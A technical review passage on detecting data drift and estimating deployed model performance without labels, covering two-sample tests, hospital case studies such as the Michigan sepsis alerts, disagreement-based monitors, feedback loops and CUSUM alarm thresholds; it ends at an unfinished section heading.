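Another test trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The engineers mark each reference case "old" and each recent case "new", train the classifier on half of them, and test it on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new cases and no shift, it will be right about half the time. On 200 held-out cases, 115 or more correct answers would be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Engineers can then look first at the cases the classifier scores as most typical of the new data.

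### What *Failing Loudly* found

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. They also varied how many images they altered and how many the monitor received. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected.

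| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The output probabilities gave the best result overall, and a deployed classifier already computes them. To the researchers' surprise, separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. Detection depended heavily on the share of images that had changed. With 100 images, the best method detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one in ten.

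Almost all of these shifts were artificial, and each test used one fixed batch of data. Later studies have applied the methods to natural changes in hospitals and to daily monitoring, where the choice of test has mattered more.

### Drift in real hospital data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A model checked each image for 14 findings. The researchers ran MMD on compressed images, on the model's outputs and on both together.

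To look for the effect of COVID-19, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. The combined monitor detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave after a delay, while the model's AUROC hardly changed. The stable AUROC does not prove that the model was unaffected, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and the labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports.

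Kore and colleagues also created shifts by adding patients of one kind to a sample of 4,000 images. The combined monitor detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed an extra 30% of patients over 65 to trigger an alarm. The researchers could not explain this difference. For men, the monitor needed an extra 40%, and with samples of 500 images it missed even an extra 50%. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays, so a monitor that needs that many could be too slow to help.

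Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They also found that comparing the model's outputs worked best, though they used MMD instead of KS tests. Their monitor detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for clots. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data revealed no shift, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A longer window contains more data but can average out a short disturbance.

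Companies now sell this kind of monitoring. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested one such platform on old X-rays from two British hospital trusts, with two commercial diagnostic tools. The platform flagged a small share of images, mostly because of poor image quality, and found few changes in the tools' outputs. The data contained no known failure, so the study shows that the platform can run in a hospital but not that it would catch a failing tool. The lead author also works for the vendor. The study has no results on inputs or outputs for one of the trusts, because the platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days.

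### The Michigan sepsis alerts

The Michigan sepsis alerts of spring 2020 are the best-known case of drift in a hospital, and nurses noticed the problem before any software did. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, which is the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when the score reached 6. After the nurses complained, the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the alerts off.

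*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the committee's chair, describes the alerts as spurious and attributes them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had presumably become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis because so many feverish patients had COVID-19.

A test on inputs cannot detect a change in what a fever means, but here the outputs changed as well. The weekly figures that Wong and colleagues published for 24 hospitals show roughly when a monitor could have raised an alarm. In the nine weeks up to and including the week of the first COVID-19 case, between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients triggered an alert on a given day. The figure rose to 10.6% the next week and 15.2% the week after. A weekly comparison could therefore have given a weak warning two weeks after the first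 case and a clear one after three, between a few days and two weeks before Michigan's pause. A single hospital's figures fluctuate more than the total for 24, which would make the early warning less certain.

The daily number of alerts fell only from 921 to 911 in the first week after the initial cases, because the hospitals had fewer patients. Counting alerts instead of patients would therefore have taken longer to reveal the change.

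According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. Many hospitals would therefore still have to rely on their nurses to notice drift.

### Alarms without harm

A two-sample test can only show that the data have changed, and many changes do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their monitor correctly detected a shift, but the model was as accurate as before. The monitor also detected a difference between the official training and test images in a dataset of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right. Researchers had treated the two sets of images as interchangeable for years.

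With more data, smaller differences trigger an alarm. With 10,000 cases per group, a gap of two percentage points on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is enough, and few real populations stay that constant from one season to the next. Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue, in which engineers stop reacting to alarms because there are too many, among the main difficulties practitioners report.

Too little data can cause false alarms of another kind if the threshold is fixed. The *population stability index*, popular in banking, sorts values into bins and adds up the following for each bin:

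(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, a total above 0.2 counts as a shift. With ten bins and only 50 recent cases, chance alone produces an average of about 9/50 = 0.18, so a monitor that checks many features will nearly always find one above 0.2. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no shift. The index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, and on fewer than two days with 200 cases. The KS test raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30.

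When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days and MMD on almost none. With its default settings, MMD compares all 14 features together, and only one had changed. The study is small, and Singh claims that a Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the counts in the tables are the same with and without it.

### Watching what the model relies on

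A monitoring system can raise fewer alarms about harmless changes by giving more weight to features that influence the model's answers. Suppose a risk score adds 0.02 for each year of age and 0.5 for each earlier hospital admission. If patients become two years older on average, the average score rises by 0.04. If they average half an admission more, it rises by 0.25, so the second change deserves more attention. Complex models don't have a fixed weight for each feature, but monitoring their outputs has a similar effect, because changes in features the model ignores don't affect the outputs.

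Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared a monitor of internal states with a monitor of outputs on two chest X-ray classifiers. They first made six changes to the classifiers' internal states that could not affect any answer. The internal-state monitor raised an alarm for all six, and the output monitor for none. They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The internal-state monitor detected 97% of these changes and the output monitor 52%.

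A system can get worse without the output monitor detecting a change. In the same experiments, changes in the outputs were the better guide to how far the predicted probabilities would deteriorate, but changes in the internal states better indicated losses in AUROC. Both kinds of monitor can also miss a feature that the model has always ignored and that becomes important when a new disease appears. Methods that estimate the error rate without labels try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones more directly.

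### How a small group disappears in the average

The opposite weakness is that a serious failure can affect too little of the data to trigger an alarm. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. The difference may not matter if every patient is affected slightly. But overall accuracy would also be 83% if it had fallen from 85% to 65% for a tenth of the patients and stayed at 85% for everyone else.

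Comparing inputs across all patients can miss a shift in a small group. Suppose dialysis patients make up 5% of 4,000 recent cases, and one of their blood values shifts by a KS gap of 0.3 while nothing changes for other patients. The gap over all patients is only 0.015, half of the 0.03 needed for an alarm. A separate test on the 200 dialysis patients would need a gap of about 0.14 to raise an alarm, so it would easily detect the shift.

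In the Toronto study, the model's performance fell much more for some patient groups than for others. After the change in BNP testing, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. The exact sizes of these drops are doubtful, because Subasri and colleagues measured uncertainty by retraining the model five times, which does not account for chance differences between small groups of patients. Kore and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. When they altered the mix of hospital sites, the average scores over all findings changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

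Monitoring each group separately makes false alarms more likely. With 20 groups and a limit of 0.05 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A Bonferroni correction brings that chance below 5%, but raises the gap needed to trigger an alarm in a group of 200 from 0.14 to about 0.18. Engineers also have to know which groups to check. The hospitals in Mississauga do not record patients' ethnicity, so nobody there could monitor ethnic groups separately.

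Singh, Xia and colleagues' method, SHIFT, searches for the groups itself. An expert sets a minimum group size and a tolerated loss of performance, and SHIFT tests whether any group of at least that size has lost more than that. MMD in effect multiplies a group's change by the group's share of the data, so it misses changes in small groups. SHIFT instead uses the average change within the group. However, it needs labels for recent cases to detect a change in how inputs relate to answers, so for that kind of shift it is better at explaining a decline than at warning of one early.

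### Checking an alarm against known causes

Information from outside the data can often explain an alarm faster than another test. If a web shop's logs show fewer young visitors, for example, Leest and colleagues suggest checking the marketing calendar, the data pipeline's error logs and the age of the stored data.

Finlayson and colleagues offer hospitals a checklist of reasons why current data may differ from the data a system was built on, grouped into changes in technology, in patients and setting, and in behaviour. Examples include new scanners, new diagnosis codes, a merger with rural clinics, and a celebrity's illness that brings in worried people with few symptoms. If staff record when these events happen, a monitor can compare data from before and after each one.

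A known cause of data shift is a reason to check a system, but it may not change the system's outputs. One cause on the checklist is the switch to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. Two of the Toronto hospitals made that switch in February 2015, and Subasri and colleagues found no resulting shift in their model's outputs.

This knowledge is also easy to lose. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often use personal judgement to write monitoring rules, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and record the reasons only in chat messages or private notes.

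## Estimating errors before the correct answers are known

Labels would show whether a shift has made a system less accurate, but they often come late, cost money or never come. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the delays. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, and of a default only months after it makes the loan. Other labels require an expert's time, as when a pathologist takes a second look at a tissue slide. If a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

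Several methods therefore try to estimate the error rate, or at least detect whether it has risen, without new labels. They can use only the deployed model, labelled reference data, and recent inputs.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose a model diagnoses bacterial sepsis in every patient with a fever, and 100 feverish patients arrive in each of two months:

| Month | What the monitor receives | Patients who have sepsis | Accuracy |
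|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 fevers, 100 diagnoses of sepsis | 90 | 90% |
| April | 100 fevers, 100 diagnoses of sepsis | 30 | 30% |

A method without labels receives identical data in both months, so it must give the same estimate both times. If it estimates 90%, it is 60 points too high in April, and if it estimates 60%, it is 30 points off in both months. More patients or better statistics would not help. Such a change can also happen without an epidemic. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines, after which the same patient data call for a different diagnosis.

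In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that, even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, one can calculate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift determine P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input. Anyone who knew P(y | x) could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original classification problem.

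Different assumptions lead to different estimates from the same data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy have a fever. A model that calls everyone with a fever ill makes 110 mistakes, an error rate of 11%. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 31%. If a fever still means what it did, 52.9% of feverish patients are healthy and 2.4% of the others are ill, so the new error rate is

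0.31 × 0.529 + 0.69 × 0.024 ≈ 18%

But perhaps the illness has become more common, and fever is as frequent among the ill and among the healthy as before. Then 30% of patients must be ill, and the error rate is

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 13%

The new inputs alone cannot show which figure is right. The first calculation is a simple case of *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to old labelled cases when similar inputs have become more common.

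Leest and colleagues show how much the wrong assumption can distort performance estimates, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a faulty database join has replaced their activity with zeros, which has no bearing on whether they will leave. They simulated both causes and compared importance weighting with *optimal transport*, which matches each new case to an old one and assumes that its label has stayed the same. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

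| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method gave accurate estimates for the cause it assumes, but for the other cause its estimates were worse than assuming that nothing had changed. That assumption also gave the best estimate when both causes were present. Leest and colleagues propose logging faults in the data pipeline as they occur, reproducing them on labelled reference data, and measuring their effect there. In their tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates, but engineers can only reproduce faults that the pipeline records.

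### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If these probabilities were reliable, their average would equal the accuracy, so a model with an average confidence of 0.9 would be right 90% of the time. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a correction fitted to reference data often stops working when the data shift.

Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence*, needs only a count of the cases below a certain confidence. Suppose a model is right on 88 of 100 labelled reference cases. The method finds the confidence t below which 12 of the 100 cases lie, say 0.71. From then on,

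estimated error rate = share of new cases with confidence below t

The confidence threshold of 0.71 makes the number of reference cases below it equal to the number of errors, which is 12. The 12 cases below the threshold need not be the 12 errors, because some errors have high confidence and some correct answers have low confidence. The method assumes that the two groups remain equal in size after the shift, so if 20 of the next 100 cases fall below 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

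In 2022 this method worked well on many image collections. On new versions of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. When the photographs showed kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data, its estimates were off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the collection, compared with 21.6 to 29.9 for average confidence.

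A newer tool, MOVAL, corrects a model's confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be underconfident about classes with few training examples and overconfident about common ones. It also averages several measures of confidence. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested it on photographs and skin images under 197 different shifts. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its estimates of precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, were still off by 24 points, too much for most medical uses. The researchers also chose a different combination of confidence measures for each task, so a new user may see a smaller improvement.

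When these estimates are wrong, they often overstate the model's performance, so a monitor that relies on them can miss a failure. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate a radar detector's performance after a shift, and that the size of the overestimate is closely related to the change in the detector's mix of answers. Using a second model can reduce the dependence on a failing model's own confidence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the deployed model's answers with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and measure how closely the deployed model agrees with the result. They report consistent improvements across datasets, though the approach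 can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

The MOVAL paper states that no method of this kind can offer a guarantee under arbitrary shifts, and it recommends labelling a small sample of new cases when the shift is severe. About 140 randomly chosen cases are enough to measure an accuracy near 90% to within five points. Labelling that many is often practical if an expert can supply the labels immediately, but no expert can do so for an outcome that lies in the future, such as a loan default.

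### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Another approach is to train a second model, an *error estimator*, on labelled cases to predict how wrong the deployed model will be on a given input. This can be easier than the original task. For example, if a model for house prices is unreliable mainly for large houses, the error estimator only has to learn that errors are larger for those houses, without being able to predict their prices.

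The obvious next step would be to average the predicted errors and raise an alarm when the average rises. Amoukou and colleagues found this unreliable, because the error estimators were poor at predicting the size of an error. Their method relies on the order of the predictions instead. Here are five houses, with errors in thousands of dollars:

| House | True error | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
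| A | 5 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 14 |
| C | 10 | 13 |
| D | 40 | 20 |
| E | 60 | 24 |

The average predicted error is 16.6, while the true average is 24.6, and the predictions put B and C in the wrong order. But a threshold of 17 on the predicted error still picks out the two houses with large errors. To count large errors, the estimator only needs to rank most of them above most small ones.

To calibrate the thresholds, a program tries many pairs, each with one threshold for the true error and one for the predicted error, on labelled data that the error estimator has not seen. It keeps the pairs for which at most 20% of the flagged cases have small errors, then selects the one that catches the largest share of large errors. In the experiments, the error estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the calibrated thresholds still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors.

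Once the system is in use, the monitor flags every case with a predicted error above the threshold. The more sensitive of Amoukou and colleagues' two tests raises an alarm when

share flagged since release > share flagged in the reference data + tolerance + margin for chance

The margin comes from a confidence sequence, a statistical bound that stays valid however often the monitor checks.

Control of false alarms depends on the assumption that cases the monitor flags despite a small true error are no more common than in the reference data. A shift towards cases that look difficult but that the model handles well would violate this assumption. Amoukou and colleagues checked it on their own data, which required labels that a real user of the method would lack. The assumption held in about half of the shifts, and in the other half these cases often exceeded their reference rate by less than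 one percentage point. The method also misses the change from March to April in the sepsis example, because the error estimator uses only the inputs.

On the artificial shifts described earlier, in which cases missing from the training data gradually appeared, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm using the true errors.

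A harder test used US census data. The researchers trained a model for each state to predict who earns more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while averaging detected 1%. Only 2% of the method's alarms were false. On average, the alarms came about 430 people after the shift, a number that a small clinic would take much longer to reach than a large lender.

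### Disagreement among equally good models

A third family of methods uses the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well. These models mostly agree on familiar cases, because the training data constrain their answers, but they can disagree on unfamiliar ones. If two models that were equally accurate on the old data disagree on 30% of new cases, at least one of them is wrong on each of those cases.

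Detectron, the method from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), deliberately searches for such disagreement. It trains new classifiers to match the deployed model on the training data and contradict it on a batch of recent cases. If they can contradict it more often on that batch than on unseen cases similar to the training data, the monitor raises an alarm. The method must train new classifiers for every batch and needs permanent access to the original training data, which privacy rules may forbid a hospital from keeping.

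Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) does all its training before release. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe its three stages in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

In the *train* stage, engineers build the model with a last layer that produces a distribution of possible scores for each answer, instead of a single score, for each input. The average over the distribution gives the model's official answer, ȳ.

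In the *calibrate* stage, a program draws m familiar cases that the model was not trained on, for example 50. It samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers to them from the distributions. For each set k, with answers ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾, it computes the share of cases on which the set differs from the official answers:

DisRate(k) = (1/m) × number of cases i for which ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ

It keeps only the highest of the 5,000 rates and repeats the procedure 1,000 times with new draws of familiar cases. The resulting 1,000 maximum rates show how much disagreement is normal.

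In the *deploy* stage, the monitor computes the same maximum for m recent cases without labels. It raises an alarm if the result is in the top 10% of the list. Users can change this percentage to match the rate of false alarms they accept. For example, suppose the most deviant set differed on 12 or more of the 50 answers in only a tenth of the rounds on familiar cases. If it differs on 14 of 50 recent cases, the monitor raises an alarm.

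Sampling takes much less computation than Detectron's search, but it produces less variety because only the last layer varies. The program also picks each answer at random according to the sampled probabilities. Without this step, the sampled sets would mostly agree with the official answers. D3M therefore partly measures the model's own uncertainty and, like confidence-based methods, may miss errors when the model is confidently wrong.

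Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets where a shift is known to reduce accuracy. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, and its test images come from a hospital not in the training data. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of small photographs that closely imitates an older one. The heart disease data also come from different hospitals. The table shows the share of 50-input tests in which each method raised an alarm. The plain shift test compares only the distribution of the model's outputs.

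| Method | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-10.1 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Detectron | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Plain shift test | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The advantage over the plain test is largest on CIFAR-10.1, whose images look almost the same as those in CIFAR-10. But on the heart data, a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones detected 98% of the shifts, more than either disagreement method.

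D3M's results also vary a lot between training runs. The standard deviation over ten runs was 0.33 on the heart data, compared with 0.04 for Detectron. One hospital's copy of the monitor might therefore detect nearly every shift, while another's might detect only a third. With 200 inputs the problem almost disappears, and the detection rate is at least 0.99 on all three datasets.

Two choices in the experiment favour D3M. The researchers counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. A user could do the same by testing the monitor before release and retraining it if necessary. The researchers also selected the settings partly by how well D3M detected the deterioration with them, which a user can't do before the deterioration happens.

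All the shifts in the table were harmful, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every change would have scored perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues tested harmless change using the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model on pre-2018 data to predict death within 14 days and applied it to each half-year up to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, performance fell clearly, and every method detected it.

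### Where disagreement misleads

Disagreement between models shows where the old data don't determine the answer, but the deployed model may still be right there. Amoukou and colleagues describe a model that separates two classes perfectly, even after the data have moved into a new region. Another model can fit the old data just as well but give different answers in the new region, and a monitor that finds this second model raises a false alarm.

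Amoukou and colleagues also report many false alarms from Detectron on health survey data. When nothing had shifted, it raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests on 100 cases each (66%) and in 88% of tests on 1,000 cases. On larger batches with shifts, it detected at least 96% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40% to 74% on the same batches, with 2% to 4% false alarms. A working statistical test should rarely raise an alarm when nothing has changed, so the 66% and 88% rates may point to a problem with how Detectron was set up for this comparison. Nobody has published a similar comparison for D3M.

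Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M and assume that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which again rules out the sepsis example. They also show that the idealised monitor can fail when the deployed model is poor, however many cases the monitor receives. If the deployed model makes many mistakes, the alternatives may make as many, so they can already differ widely on familiar cases, and extra disagreement after a shift doesn't stand out.

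### When a useful prediction changes its own label

Even when labels arrive, they can mislead, because people act on predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is at risk of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When a doctor responds to the warning by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model appears from the records to have exaggerated the risk.

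Suppose such a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk and another 100 a 10% risk. Without warnings, 40 and 10 of them would develop low blood pressure, and the model's AUROC would be 0.70. If doctors treat the first group and reduce its risk to 10%, ten patients in each group develop low blood pressure, and the AUROC drops to 0.50, the value for random guessing. A monitor that uses labels would report a complete failure, although the model helped protect 30 patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows the better a model works in practice.

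A model can also cause the outcome it predicts. If it predicts that a treatment won't help certain patients, doctors may withhold the treatment, and the patients then do badly, as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses when a model can cause such harm while its measured performance stays good.

One proposed solution is to hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients and check its predictions against their outcomes. This gives sound estimates, but doctors may come to rely on the warnings, and withholding them from some patients is hard to justify. Hospitals could instead monitor health outcomes, for example by counting cases of low blood pressure. That count also depends on how well the treatment works and how sick the patients are, so it could rise even if the model were working as intended.

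Using only untreated patients creates a new bias, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) explains. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk, and their number changes with doctors' trust in the model. In the example, suppose doctors leave 20 of the 100 high-risk patients untreated, and eight of these develop low blood pressure. The AUROC among all untreated patients is then 0.66. If doctors later trust the model more and leave only five high-risk patients untreated, of whom two develop low blood pressure, the AUROC falls to 0.57, although the model is as good as before.

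Statistical methods for estimating cause and effect can correct for this. If doctors leave one in five high-risk patients untreated, each untreated patient counts five times, which brings the AUROC back to 0.70. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers this kind of adjustment for a model that predicts hospital readmission, where patients with high scores tend to get more follow-up care. The correction works only if the records include the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, and if some high-risk patients go untreated.

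Feng and colleagues designed a monitor for this situation that accumulates evidence and compares it with an alarm limit that changes over time. They applied it to a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery during the pandemic. They also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay detection of its decline. If only five high-risk patients were untreated, for example, the estimate for the whole group would depend on those five outcomes.

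## Deciding when to raise the alarm

Distances from reference data, estimated error rates and counts of labelled errors all fluctuate by chance, so engineers have to set a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay but produces more false alarms. A monitor may also run for years, long enough to encounter fluctuations that are very unlikely on any given day.

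### Why daily checks end in a false alarm

If engineers test each day's cases separately and raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05, a healthy system has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm each day. Over n days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days. The chance also grows when the tests use overlapping data, such as a 14-day window that moves forward daily, but it grows more slowly.

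*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on a common way of checking language models that grade other models' answers, which compares the grader's scores with human scores over a rolling window and reruns a 5% significance test after every new observation. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. When the grader did change, 16 of the 60 apparent detections came before the change.

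Engineers could divide the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm among all future tests, giving each later test a smaller share. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows that this method wastes data, because it treats tests that share most of their cases as unrelated.

Any method has to trade speed against false alarms. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a stream of numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose average rose from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, their monitor raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

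### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The monitor in that simulation was CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. For each case, it computes the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the case fits a failing system than a healthy one:

ℓ = ln(probability of this case if the system is failing / probability if it is healthy)

Take a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and suppose that engineers want to know when its error rate reaches 10%. An error gives ℓ = ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693, and a correct answer gives ℓ = ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. CUSUM adds these values to a running score W but never lets it fall below zero:

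new W = max(0, old W + ℓ), with an alarm when W ≥ h

Starting from zero, the answers right, wrong, right, right, wrong produce the scores 0, 0.69, 0.64, 0.59 and 1.28. It takes 13 correct answers in a row to cancel one error, so the score keeps climbing only when errors come close together. Without the reset at zero, a year of good results would push the score far down, and new errors would first have to bring it back up to zero. The reset also helps to date the failure, which most likely began when W was last at zero.

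While the model is healthy, the average change per case before any reset is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.0167. After the change it is

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0207

This average gain is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old behaviour. The detection delay is roughly h divided by the gain.

The threshold h determines how often false alarms occur. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that a healthy system runs for at least eʰ cases on average before a false alarm. Setting h = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 therefore guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases. The table shows the approximate delay at this threshold for three sizes of failure, with CUSUM set up for each size.

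| Error rate rises from 5% to | Average gain per case | Delay in cases | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0010 | 9,300 | 93 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 450 | 22 |
| 20% | 0.1398 | 66 | 10 |

Small failures take disproportionately long to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses CUSUM on right and wrong answers to monitor companies that host language models, gives the general rule that the delay grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the change in accuracy. Making false alarms rarer adds much less delay. Raising h to 13.8 gives an average of at least a million cases between false alarms, and the delay for a 10% error rate grows only by half, to about 670 cases.

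These delays are approximations, and the bound on false alarms is very cautious. In the example with a 10% error rate, the average time to a false alarm is around 800,000 cases by a more precise calculation, instead of 10,000. A threshold of about 4.9 would be enough to keep the average at 10,000 cases and would cut the delay to about 200. Engineers can find such a threshold by simulating a healthy system. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If one user sends the same hard question 20 times, the errors cluster and the monitor may raise an alarm even though the system has not changed.

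Engineers using CUSUM also have to guess how bad the failure will be. If they set it up for an error rate of 10%, the score tends to rise only when the true rate exceeds 7.2%. At 7%, the score keeps drifting back to zero, and an alarm could take a very long time. Setting CUSUM up for a smaller rise avoids this problem but slows the response to large failures.

Accepting a range of behaviour also lengthens the delay. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that the delay then depends on how far the system's actual behaviour is from the nearest acceptable behaviour. If operators accept any error rate up to 6%, the monitor has to distinguish 10% from 6% instead of from 5%, and the delay rises from about 450 cases to about 770.

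*Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that no monitor can have the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, so theorists compare worst-case delays. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, with a small modification, CUSUM's worst-case delay is exactly the shortest possible. Both results assume that cases are independent and that behaviour before and after the change is known.

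Accumulating evidence also helps in practice. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested monitors that score each token, or word fragment, of a language model's output for signs that the model has started making things up. Feeding one classifier's scores into CUSUM, instead of comparing each score with a threshold, shortened the detection delay by 4.5 tokens (95% interval 1.8 to 7.1) at the same average time between false alarms.

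### Two guarantees about false alarms

A monitor with a finite average time between false alarms will eventually raise one, however long that average is. A stricter guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 1% over the system's whole life. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out that a monitor can't have both a finite average and this limit, because if it has a 99% chance of never raising a false alarm, its average time to one is infinite.

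An average can also hide early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm immediately half the time, and after 20,000 cases otherwise, has an average of 10,000 cases. CUSUM is safer because its chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/eʰ. With h = 9.21, that is at most 10% for the first 1,000 cases.

The better choice depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm only prompts an engineer to look at a chart, an occasional false one may be acceptable, and the weaker guarantee allows faster detection. If it automatically shuts down a hospital system, the operators may want the strict guarantee. But the strict guarantee applies to each monitor separately, so a company that runs 1,000 monitors with a 1% limit could still get about ten false alarms.

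### Testing by betting

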